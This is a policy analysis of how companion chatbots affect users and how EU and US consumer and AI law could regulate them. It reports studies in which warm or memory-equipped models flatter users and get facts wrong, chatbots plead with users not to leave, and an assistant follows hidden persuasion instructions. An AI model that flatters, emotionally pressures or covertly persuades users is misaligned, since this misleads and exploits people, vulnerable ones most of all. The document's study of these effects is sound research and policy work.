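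These results may not apply to every warm chatbot. The models tested are now old, and large developers may reward warmth and accuracy together in training. Small companies that make companion chatbots are more likely to use simple methods like those in the study. Still, OpenAI withdrew a personality update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it had made the model too sycophantic.

Disclosure would do little about this problem, since a user who knows that a chatbot is software can still get a wrong answer about a medicine. It would be more useful to require developers to test accuracy with messages from sad or mistaken users. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, all the warm models except the smallest did about as well as the originals, so a developer that relied on those tests could miss the fault.

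### Adolescents

The experiments above tested adults, but much of the political concern is about teenagers. A 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, which De Freitas cites, found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 13% used one daily. A third had chosen an AI over a person for an important or serious conversation.

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) reports one of the few experiments with adolescents aged 11 to 15. In it, 284 adolescents, each with a parent, read two conversations in which a chatbot helped a student whose ideas classmates had ignored. In one, the chatbot wrote "I care" and "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the other, it explained that AI doesn't experience feelings and gave similar advice in a neutral tone.

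Among the adolescents who gave a clear answer, 67% preferred the friendly chatbot, 14% preferred the neutral one and the rest liked both equally. On five-point scales, they rated the friendly chatbot 0.8 points higher for emotional closeness, 0.7 for human-likeness and 0.3 for trust. These ratings are worrying if friendly chatbots also make more mistakes, because young users would then put more trust in the less reliable chatbot.

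Kim and colleagues' figures cast doubt on their further conclusion that adolescents found both chatbots equally helpful and so would lose little with a plainer style. The friendly chatbot scored 4.29 for helpfulness and the neutral one 3.88. This gap is larger than the gap in trust, which they treat as real, and with so many participants it would almost certainly be significant in a simple comparison of the averages. It disappeared only in an analysis that adjusted for characteristics such as age. A regulator should expect some young users to find a plainer chatbot less helpful.

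The friendly style seems to appeal to ordinary teenagers, although the researchers claim that vulnerable ones are especially drawn to it. Those who preferred it had an average anxiety score of 51.3, on a scale where 50 is typical for their age. They did report more anxiety and stress than those who preferred the neutral style, and their parents described poorer family relationships. But the 35 or so adolescents who preferred the neutral style were unusually calm, with an average anxiety score of 44.9. A safeguard that applied only to teenagers in distress would therefore probably miss most of those who prefer the friendly style.

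Most parents (53%) also preferred the friendly chatbot for their child, although 29% picked the neutral one, compared with 14% of adolescents choosing for themselves. If a rule left the choice to parents, many children would therefore still get the friendly style.

The adolescents read the conversations rather than taking part in them, so the study can't show whether friendly talk makes them attached. It also can't show whether they react more strongly than adults. A regulator who restricts such talk for minors is acting on evidence from adults and general knowledge of adolescent development. That may be reasonable, since a month-long trial designed to make children attached to a chatbot would be hard to justify.

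### Relief from loneliness

Some of the evidence that companion chatbots help people comes from De Freitas, who also exposed the farewell tactics. In experiments he reviews, including his own, people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. It helped about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-focused AI assistant. The main reason seems to be that people felt heard. The comparison with the task-focused assistant suggests that a ban on warm conversation would take away some of this benefit.

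The benefit does not seem to build up. Over a week of daily conversations, people felt relief after each session, but the effect did not grow. Similarly, in a trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendly models briefly lifted people's mood but did not improve their social health over a month.

Longer trials have produced mixed results. In a six-week study of college students that De Freitas describes, a companion designed for well-being reduced loneliness and improved emotional well-being compared with no app. This comparison may exaggerate the app's benefit, since students who received it may have expected to feel better. Guingrich and Graziano, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), used a better comparison, randomly assigning 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games for three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on social health.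 With about 90 people in each group, they could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.4 or more, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a supportive chatbot. De Freitas points out that the human pairs had met briefly in person first, which may have given them an advantage. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat chatbots as a full substitute for company. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. This link alone doesn't show which causes which, because people with little company may also turn to chatbots more.

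An hour of relief from loneliness is still valuable, even if the benefit doesn't last a month. De Freitas also cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. Self-reports can't show what would have happened without the app, but a regulator should take them seriously before removing a companion that people already depend on. Rules on how chatbots respond to farewells are much less likely to harm these people. Users seem to feel less lonely because a chatbot listens and responds with care, and it can do both without objecting when they leave.

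## Memory, personalisation and long acquaintance

A language model keeps nothing from a conversation once it ends. To give a chatbot a memory, a developer stores information outside the model and adds it to the prompt, the text the model reads before replying. That information may be a list of facts ("vegetarian, two children"), past chats or summaries of them, or a profile of the user. A profile can also draw on data from outside the chat. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google's Gemini can use a person's search history, and Meta's AI app can use their activity on Facebook and Instagram.

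A user's past conversations usually fit in a model's prompt. The 38 students in that study each produced about 34,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of conversation in two weeks. Some models accept more than a million tokens, so their prompts could hold over a year of chats at that rate.

A chatbot's memory could influence users in three ways. A chatbot that asks about last week's hospital appointment may seem to care. It could use what it knows about a user's beliefs and worries to choose persuasive arguments. And a user who has told it about their life for months loses that history if they leave.

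### The sense of being known

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues tested memory directly. A randomly chosen half of the participants had a chatbot that began each session with no memory of earlier ones. For the other half, GPT-4o summarised each conversation, noting facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, the chatbot's advice, and anything the chatbot had said about itself. The researchers put these summaries in the chatbot's prompt and instructed it to use them.

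Participants clearly noticed the memory, rating the chatbot with it 83.6 out of 100 for seeming to remember earlier conversations and the one without it 33.0. Memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their emotional or social health, and its effects on attachment were mostly null. Memory moved people 3.0 points towards seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool, and raised their impression that AI assistants are conscious by 4.5 points. The friendly manner had much larger effects on both.

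Friendliness alone also made chatbots seem more personalised. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a friendly version rated it 13.2 points higher on personalisation than those with a cold one. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this illusion may explain why real memory added so little.

A rule that limited a companion chatbot's memory but not its conversational style would probably do little to reduce users' attachment. Inspectors also cannot rely on users to say whether a product stores their data, because a warm chatbot can seem to remember things it has no record of.

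People may feel remembered partly because they feel close to the AI. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) reports that people feel remembered partly because the conversation as a whole seems coherent and rewarding. But obvious lapses still matter. One participant stopped trying to build a relationship with the AI after it forgot things, and used it for speaking practice instead.

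*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, also found that memory had little effect on closeness. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for advice about relationships. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's had neither. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, and neither memory nor the profile sped this up. The researchers planned the trial to detect effects of about d = 0.3, so it could have missed a smaller one. The topic also changed daily, which may account for some of the growing closeness.

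Memory may have led people to reveal more about themselves. The number of personal details in their messages rose by 0.25 per session in the memory group and by 0.16 in the group without personalisation, although the two groups described their conversations as equally intimate. This result is tentative because the analysis was exploratory and the difference between the groups' overall averages narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

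After the first session, people with either kind of personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know someone too soon. But the drop was almost as large for the chatbot with memory, which had nothing to remember on the first day, so the extra instructions about personalising replies are a likelier cause.

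### Memory and flattery

Memory can also make a chatbot more flattering. Jain and colleagues gave five models the students' past conversations, or profiles based on them, and asked for advice on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They checked how often the replies failed to suggest the writer had done anything wrong. Adding a profile increased this kind of flattery by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, though Llama became 25% more flattering when it had the full chats.

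Knowledge of the user can't explain all of this, because Llama also became 15% more flattering, and Gemini 9% more, with invented conversations that had nothing to do with the user. Political explanations, by contrast, reflected a student's views more strongly only when the model could work out those views.

A developer that tests for flattery only in new conversations could miss the problem. Regulators could require tests with memory switched on, and GPT-5.1's result suggests that a product can have memory and still pass. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes a useful additional test of whether a chatbot goes along with a false memory, such as when a user wrongly insists that it called a medicine safe last week.

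### Personal data and political persuasion

Personal information adds little to a chatbot's power to change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and trained others on such information along with details such as age, gender and party. No method of personalisation added more than one percentage point to the change in people's opinions, and other changes to the chatbot added more.

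| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | +0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Selecting the replies that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | +2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 |

These chatbots had only a short questionnaire, far less than an AI companion learns from months of private conversation. Personalisation may also work differently in selling than in politics. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Matz and colleagues in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's personalities were more persuasive than generic ones, including in marketing. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) calls the findings on personalisation conflicting, and suggests this may be because researchers personalise in different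 ways.

A chatbot doesn't need to know someone well to persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the chatbots that beat expert persuaders were talking to strangers. Their advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they supplied, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A chatbot held to human speed and message length made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters the researchers had coached. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9.

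Repeated conversations with a familiar assistant might have a larger cumulative effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Participants first used a general-purpose assistant for four weeks, and those who already used AI could bring a summary of their preferences from their old chatbot. For the next eight weeks, the assistant in one group had hidden instructions to argue against each participant's opinion on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

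The hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The main reason is that the assistant seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. The remarks also had a weak effect on the people who did see them, estimated at 0.068. The passages about basic income had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

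The tenfold gap probably exaggerates the lasting difference, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, before it could fade. They also kept the hidden instructions restrained. Passing remarks were not powerfully persuasive even after four weeks of acquaintance, but the experiment can't show what memory or familiarity contributed, because every group had the same familiar assistant.

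Users did little to resist the company's tactic. They were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it, but they did not send significantly fewer messages. Audits are a better safeguard than relying on users to resist, because hidden persuasion has to appear in the replies, which an outsider can compare over time.

To reduce political persuasion, a regulator would achieve more by targeting instructions to persuade than by limiting memory. Purchases and donations need separate evidence because persuasion can affect actions and opinions differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but their effects on people's opinions did not predict their effects on people's actions.

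### When a companion changes or forgets

Fewer experiments have examined memory's third influence, which is to make leaving harder. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that people who have confided in one AI for years find switching psychologically as well as practically difficult, and that a right to move this history to another service would weaken the hold of large companies. The summaries that participants brought to the eight-week experiment show that a simple version of this is already feasible. But a summary carries over facts and preferences, not the way a particular model talks. A user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) could have rebuilt a character elsewhere but said it "would not feel like the same companion".

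Users can also lose a companion while still using the app, if an update erases their shared history. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) describes a Replika update in December 2020 that did this, and finds that users reacted with grief rather than annoyance. A change of personality can have a similar effect. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users mourned their companions even though they could still talk to them. In a study that De Freitas summarises, Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology. They expected to mourn only the loss of a beloved pet more.

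General-purpose assistants can cause the same distress. One man interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) said that OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o had "lobotomized" the romantic companion he had spent months creating. But some reports of a changed personality may reflect ordinary variation in a chatbot's replies. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that members of a Reddit community also complained of personality changes when the model version had not changed.

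*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It collected 30 cases in which a company changed or withdrew an AI companion. For 19 of them, it analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it, using three unrelated forums to account for general trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. The increases tended to be larger when a change removed something users relied on to keep up the relationship, or when the company gave them little help with the transition.

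These results probably overstate the effect of a typical update. Do and colleagues included a change only if users had lost access altogether or there was evidence that they had reacted badly to it. People who post on Reddit about a companion may also be unusually attached to it, and a controversy can attract new people to a forum. Still, a rise in suicidal language is serious enough for a regulator to plan for, even if it affects few users.

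Safety rules can cause this distress. Companies made 15 of the 30 changes for safety or regulatory reasons. In another change, the companion app Chai experimented with showing users only the last 14 days of their chats. Users objected, saying they went back to old conversations to reread and resume them. A law that made every companion forget after a fixed period would cause a similar loss.

### Privacy as a separate reason to limit memory

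Privacy is a reason to limit memory whether or not memory persuades people. A stored account of someone's illness or marriage can leak, or the company can use it for advertising. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) points out that human memory fades, whereas anything a user tells an AI companion may be stored permanently. If memory also leads people to reveal more without noticing, as the Google DeepMind trial tentatively suggests, the privacy risk grows with use.

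Protecting privacy requires rules on what data a company stores, how long it keeps them and how else it uses them. A limit on how far back a chatbot may recall, such as New York's twelve-hour limit, protects privacy only if the company also deletes the data. Letting users see, correct and erase what a product has stored about them addresses the risk more directly, without forcing anyone to lose a companion's memory. Persuasion is a weaker reason to restrict memory, at least for politics. For sales, nobody has yet run the most relevant experiment, which would test a long-standing companion's product recommendations with and without access to what the user has confided.

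A regulator that decides to shorten memory should treat existing users differently from new ones, who have no shared history to lose. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, a warning before an AI interaction ended reduced people's sense of loss, especially among the most attached. Existing users should therefore get notice of the change and time to download their conversations.

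## When a human-like cue is an unlawful dark pattern

A dark pattern is a design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make, by deceiving, pressuring or obstructing them. EU and US laws already forbid many dark patterns without mentioning voices, faces or feelings, so a regulator may be able to act against a human-like cue without a new rule. Whether it can depends on how the cue affects the user's decision, and the legal test for that differs from law to law.

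An example makes the tests easier to compare. A man pays €15 a month for a companion chatbot. When he taps "cancel subscription", the chatbot writes "I'll be sad if you leave" above the confirmation button. The message appears once, and the button works.

### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

This 2005 directive is the EU's main law on how businesses treat consumers. *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), a statement from BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, calls it a "safety net" beneath newer, narrower digital laws.

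Under the directive's general rule, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence (the care that consumers can reasonably expect from an honest trader) and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. The more specific tests for misleading and aggressive practices both require that the practice is likely to lead the average consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. Such decisions include keeping or cancelling a subscription.

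A practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive people about, for example, the nature of the product or the trader's motives. The companion's message that it is sad arguably does both, since the software feels no sadness and the company's motive is to keep a subscriber. The company would reply that the average consumer, whom EU law takes to be reasonably well informed and observant, knows that a chatbot has no feelings. The evidence is mixed. Most participants in the ten-country project rated a chatbot as conscious, but hardly any brought up consciousness unprompted. An authority would also have to show that people were likely to keep paying because they believed the claim. The misleading-practice test doesn't cover users who know the sadness is fictional but still hesitate out of politeness.

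The test for aggressive practices fits better because it doesn't require a false belief. A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence is likely to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. An authority could argue that a company gains this power when a user confides in its product for months and grows attached to it. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on phone contracts that customers signed in front of a courier. It held that the courier's presence alone was not aggressive, but that conduct which made customers uncomfortable or confused their thinking could be.

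One mild sentence above a working cancel button probably doesn't impair anyone's choice significantly. The case that the design is unlawful is much stronger if the companion pleads again on the next screen, or if the user has to argue with it before cancelling. The best evidence so far is indirect. In the farewell study, pleading delayed people who wanted to end a chat, but the researchers did not test whether pleading stops subscribers from cancelling.

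The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, and one entry, from 2005, bans an appeal to pity close to the one in the example. Traders may not explicitly tell consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. But a companion that says it will be sad, or even that it will be deleted, is not talking about the trader's livelihood, so the entry doesn't clearly apply.

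Whether a practice is unlawful can depend on the user. The authority judges a practice from the viewpoint of an average member of a vulnerable group if the practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour and the trader could reasonably foresee this. The group must be clearly identifiable and especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. A company that advertises companionship to isolated older people would struggle to argue that it could not foresee their reaction. The directive does not list loneliness, but the European Commission, in non-binding guidance from 2021, interprets the list as open to vulnerabilities that depend on circumstances.

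An authority does not have to prove intent, negligence or actual loss. The one situation where the company's knowledge matters is when it exploits a serious misfortune, which counts towards aggression only if the company is aware of it. Awareness is harder to judge with an AI companion that remembers conversations. If a user has told it about his wife's death, the company has a record on its servers, but possibly no employee has read it. A court would have to decide whether having the record amounts to awareness.

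Courts and authorities can require a trader to back up its factual claims, which would be difficult for a company whose product generates messages saying it is sad. But the authority normally has to show that the message puts pressure on people and is likely to change their decisions.

### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The companion's message fits this description well, but the article probably doesn't apply to it. The article covers only online platforms, which store what users post and spread it to the public, and a private chat is not public in this sense. It also exempts most small companies. An app where users publish characters for one another might count as a platform for that part of its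 service.

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 25 also excludes practices covered by the consumer directive or the EU's data protection law (the GDPR). Discouraging a paying customer from cancelling is a commercial practice, so consumer law would normally govern the case. Proof of intent would not be needed under the Digital Services Act, since its recitals cover interfaces that distort choices either on purpose or in effect.

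The largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that a short-video platform's addictive design, with features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay, broke the Act, according to the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026). A companion app would have these duties only if it counted as a platform and had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

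### Article 5 of the AI Act

The AI Act applies to chatbots directly, and companies that break its prohibitions risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), has four elements:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
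3. The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

The companion's cancellation message could meet the first three conditions and still fail the fourth, significant harm, because another month's subscription costs only €15. Significant harm becomes plausible if the same companion spends months discouraging a depressed user from seeing friends or seeking help. An authority would then need to examine the whole conversation history, not just the cancellation message.

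Article 5(1)(b) bans the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it has the same harm threshold. It clearly covers children and people with dementia. It may not cover an adult who is simply lonely, since the recitals' examples of a "specific social or economic situation" are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority.

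The role of intent is less clear than in consumer law. The word "purposefully" suggests that someone must have planned the manipulation, but the ban also covers techniques that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour, and the recitals state that the company need not have intended the harm. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 focus on what a technique objectively aims to do, and accept that a system can learn manipulative behaviour in training without anyone planning it. Chatbots can learn to plead with users in this way.

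### Section 5 of the US FTC Act

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they buy or do. If a company aims the practice at a particular group, such as teenagers, the FTC judges it from that group's viewpoint.

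"I'll be sad if you leave" is again a false claim, and it probably affects some people's decisions. The dispute would be about whether a reasonable adult takes it literally. The FTC would have a much stronger case if the company advertised a companion that "really cares", or if the chatbot insisted its feelings were real when a user asked.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses can add up to substantial injury if many people suffer them. If 100,000 subscribers each paid for one unwanted month, they would lose €1.5 million in total. But the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness does not ordinarily count emotional impact as injury, which rules out most of the harms people worry about with companions. The user in the example can also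 avoid the loss by pressing the button. Unfairness is therefore a weak basis for action against a single message, but a better one against a chatbot that obstructs cancellation. A separate US law requires online sellers to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges.

The FTC does not have to prove intent for either test, but to obtain civil penalties it may have to show that the company knew it was breaking the law.

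### A pleasant voice under the same tests

Suppose the same app reads out "Your subscription will end on 30 June" in a warm synthetic voice. The voice may well affect behaviour, since people in the 28-day trial by Fang and colleagues used ChatGPT for longer with an engaging voice than with text. But influencing people is not enough to break these laws, and friendly staff and comfortable chairs also keep customers in a shop longer. The voice makes no false claim and pressures no one.

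| Test | "I'll be sad if you leave" | Pleasant voice | Must an authority prove intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: misleading practice | Possible, if people believe the claim and keep paying because of it | No, unless the voice hides who or what is speaking | No |
| EU: aggressive practice | The best fit, above all if the message is repeated or the user is vulnerable | No | No, but awareness of a misfortune can count |
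| EU: Article 25, Digital Services Act | Usually outside its scope | Usually outside its scope | No |
| EU: Article 5(1)(a) and (b), AI Act | Only with significant harm | Very unlikely | No intent to harm; the meaning of "purposefully" is debatable |
| US: deception | Possible, if reasonable users believe the claim | No, unless the voice misleads | No |
| US: unfairness | Weak if cancelling is easy | No | No |

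The result for the voice can change depending on how the company uses it. If a telephone bot introduced itself to EU consumers as AI and then as "the dispatcher", as the Chinese freight company's bot did, an authority could argue that its human-sounding speech helped to mislead them about who was calling. A copy of a relative's voice is a clearer case. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act use a chatbot that imitates a friend or relative to defraud someone as an example of a deceptive technique. Giving users the information about AI that Article 50 of the AI Act requires does not necessarily satisfy these tests, because a user who knows he is talking to software can still feel pressure from it.

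### Known patterns and tests of real products

These laws leave authorities to work out which chatbot behaviours deserve attention. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, has drawn up a taxonomy of 37 dark patterns in chatbots, which gives investigators a common vocabulary. Under the legal tests, whether a listed pattern is unlawful still depends on who sees it, when, and what it is likely to make them do.

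The most direct attempt to compare companion chatbots with EU law is a report by BEUC and DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at SciencesPo in Paris. A team from the clinic posed as vulnerable users and tested Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI in a range of situations. When a tester asked Replika to be their girlfriend, it accepted and said it had thought about asking the same thing. The report found that Replika had strong guardrails but fostered dependency, that Character AI allowed deception and sexualised content without protections, and that My AI limited some features for young users but still raised concerns.

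The result for Replika is the most instructive because it suggests that a product can filter dangerous content well and still encourage attachment. A regulator who checked only for sexual or violent replies would have passed it. But the tests show only what these products can produce. Before calling the behaviour aggressive, an authority would also need evidence of how often real users see it and whether it changes their decisions.

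The report finds gaps in each of the main laws. It considers the consumer directive outdated for digital products, and it doubts that vulnerable people can meaningfully consent to the use of their intimate conversations with an AI companion. Its criticism of the AI Act is partly overstated, because the Act's recitals already mention serious effects on psychological health. The report argues that the Act's requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm, and that the Act should recognise such harm without requiring physical harm as well. The main difficulty is proving that a chatbot caused the damage in someone who may have been unwell or isolated before using it, so the report's proposal to ease the burden of proof for victims would help more than a new definition of harm.

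### Enforcement so far

The best-known European action against a companion chatbot was based on data protection failures, not manipulation. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, and in May 2025 it announced a €5 million fine. According to the BEUC report, the authority found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check users' ages well enough.

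Data protection law suits this kind of case because an authority can establish that a privacy policy is inadequate without proving that anyone made a distorted decision. But the company can correct all these failings without changing the cues. Replika could have a lawful privacy policy and reliable age checks and still tell adults that it will miss them.

In the United States, the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm, especially to children and teenagers. This kind of inquiry is a study, and receiving an order is not an accusation of breaking the law. But the inquiry can show whether a company measured how its emotional messages affected users and kept the messages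 because they worked, which outside researchers rarely see. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, but company records of these measurements would be good evidence that a message affected people's decisions.

US states have their own consumer laws, and Utah sued Snap over My AI in June 2025. The BEUC report lists this among several cases that allege manipulative chatbot design. Families have also brought private claims, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The claims in these cases are allegations, and none of the cases gives a regulator a precedent for treating an expression of sadness as unlawful in itself.

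The FTC has had more success with conventional dark patterns. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle charges that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling hard. An AI companion that delays cancellation would fit this line of cases more easily than one that talks about its feelings during an ordinary chat.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

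On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, COM(2026) 1100, which would replace the consumer directive of 2005. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it before it becomes law, and its rules would apply 12 months after it entered into force.

The new act would be a regulation, which applies directly, rather than a directive, which each country has to write into its own law. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the more important reason for the switch is enforcement, because the Commission can itself enforce only rules that apply directly. In large cross-border cases, it could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

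Several changes would affect the companion's message. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out that Article 3(3) would confirm that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. The Commission already reads the directive this way, but a clear rule would make it easier to act against a free companion that pleads with users to keep chatting.

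**Emotional pressure**

Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Its wording resembles that of the Digital Services Act, but the ban would cover every trader with an online interface. The ban also covers how a trader operates an interface, and people use chatbots mainly through conversation, so a developer's argument that a chatbot's sentences are content and not part of an interface seems weak.

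A new blacklist would prohibit ten dark patterns in all circumstances. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, an Italian news report on a leaked draft, lists all ten, and none is a chatbot's claim to have feelings. Some could still apply to a companion chatbot. One is making refusal of an offer look like the wrong choice, which might cover "You're making a mistake, we're so good together" when a user declines to renew. Another is constantly pressing users to change a choice they have already made, which could cover repeated pleading but not a single message. The list also includes misleading notifications that suggest someone has contacted the user. An alert reading "Anna sent you a message" could qualify if Anna is a chatbot character and the user might take her for a person.

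The Commission could add more digital patterns to the blacklist without a new law. If experiments showed that expressions of sadness stop subscribers from cancelling, the Commission could ban them. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power and want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices.

**Addictive features and AI chatbots.** Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. According to 东方财富网, the leaked draft included AI systems that simulate a personal relationship to encourage people to keep interacting. Adults would have the right to switch such features off. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the duty covers features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or can reasonably be foreseen to do so. The duty would therefore still apply to behaviour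 that emerged in training if the company could have foreseen the effect.

The off switch suits a general-purpose assistant better than a companion. Someone who uses an assistant for work may be glad to turn off its jokes and expressions of concern. In a companion app, the simulated relationship is the product, and the most attached users are probably the least likely to switch it off. The app might also show them messages pleading with them to leave it on, although this would probably break Article 29, which bans conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules.

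A pleasant voice is not on the blacklist. The company would have to provide an off switch only if it could foresee that the voice would encourage compulsive use, which the 28-day trial did not establish.

The proposal would reduce what an authority has to prove. An authority would not have to show that a blacklisted practice distorts decisions. Under Article 5(4)(c), any breach of the act's chapter on digital fairness would also be unfair in itself, so a company that failed to provide a required off switch would break the law even if no one could show an effect on users. For a message not covered by these rules, the authority would still need evidence of manipulation or distortion.

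Campaigners asked for more before the proposal appeared. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) called for requiring traders to prove that their designs do not exploit consumers' vulnerability. European Digital Rights' *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) recommended that the law presume addictive design unfair if it removes cues to stop or uses emotional profiling. Shifting the burden of proof has a practical advantage for AI companions, because the company holds the conversations, the cancellation records and any test results.

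**Vulnerability.** Article 5(3) would extend the definition of a vulnerable consumer beyond disability, age and credulity to any specific misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair someone's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances. A recent bereavement would probably qualify. Ordinary loneliness might not be grave enough, although it is one of the most common reasons people use AI companions.

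### The critics' case

Critics disagree about whether the proposal goes too far or not far enough. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that it leaves users to protect themselves. She objects that the Commission considered having attention-maximising features off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to be opt-in, though this doesn't measure public opinion. She also draws a comparison with cookie banners, which is persuasive because a company that profits from a feature has an incentive to make the switch for it hard to find.

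She also asks whether a company could use the switch as a defence for manipulation. It might argue that a user who left the relationship mode on had accepted the pleading that came with it. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating that an off switch does not make an otherwise unfair practice lawful.

ITIF (2026), a US technology think tank, calls "addictive design" a made-up category and says that no clinical evidence shows that the listed features cause addiction. The largest chatbot trials give this objection some support, since they found modest effects on attachment and reliance and did not diagnose addiction in anyone. But consumer law has never required a medical diagnosis. It tests whether a practice distorts people's decisions, and someone can stay in a chat longer than they wanted without having a disorder. ITIF makes a stronger point when it asks how "excessive" use of a chatbot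 differs from a long evening with a good book. If the final text doesn't answer this, companies and authorities will have to guess what counts as excessive.

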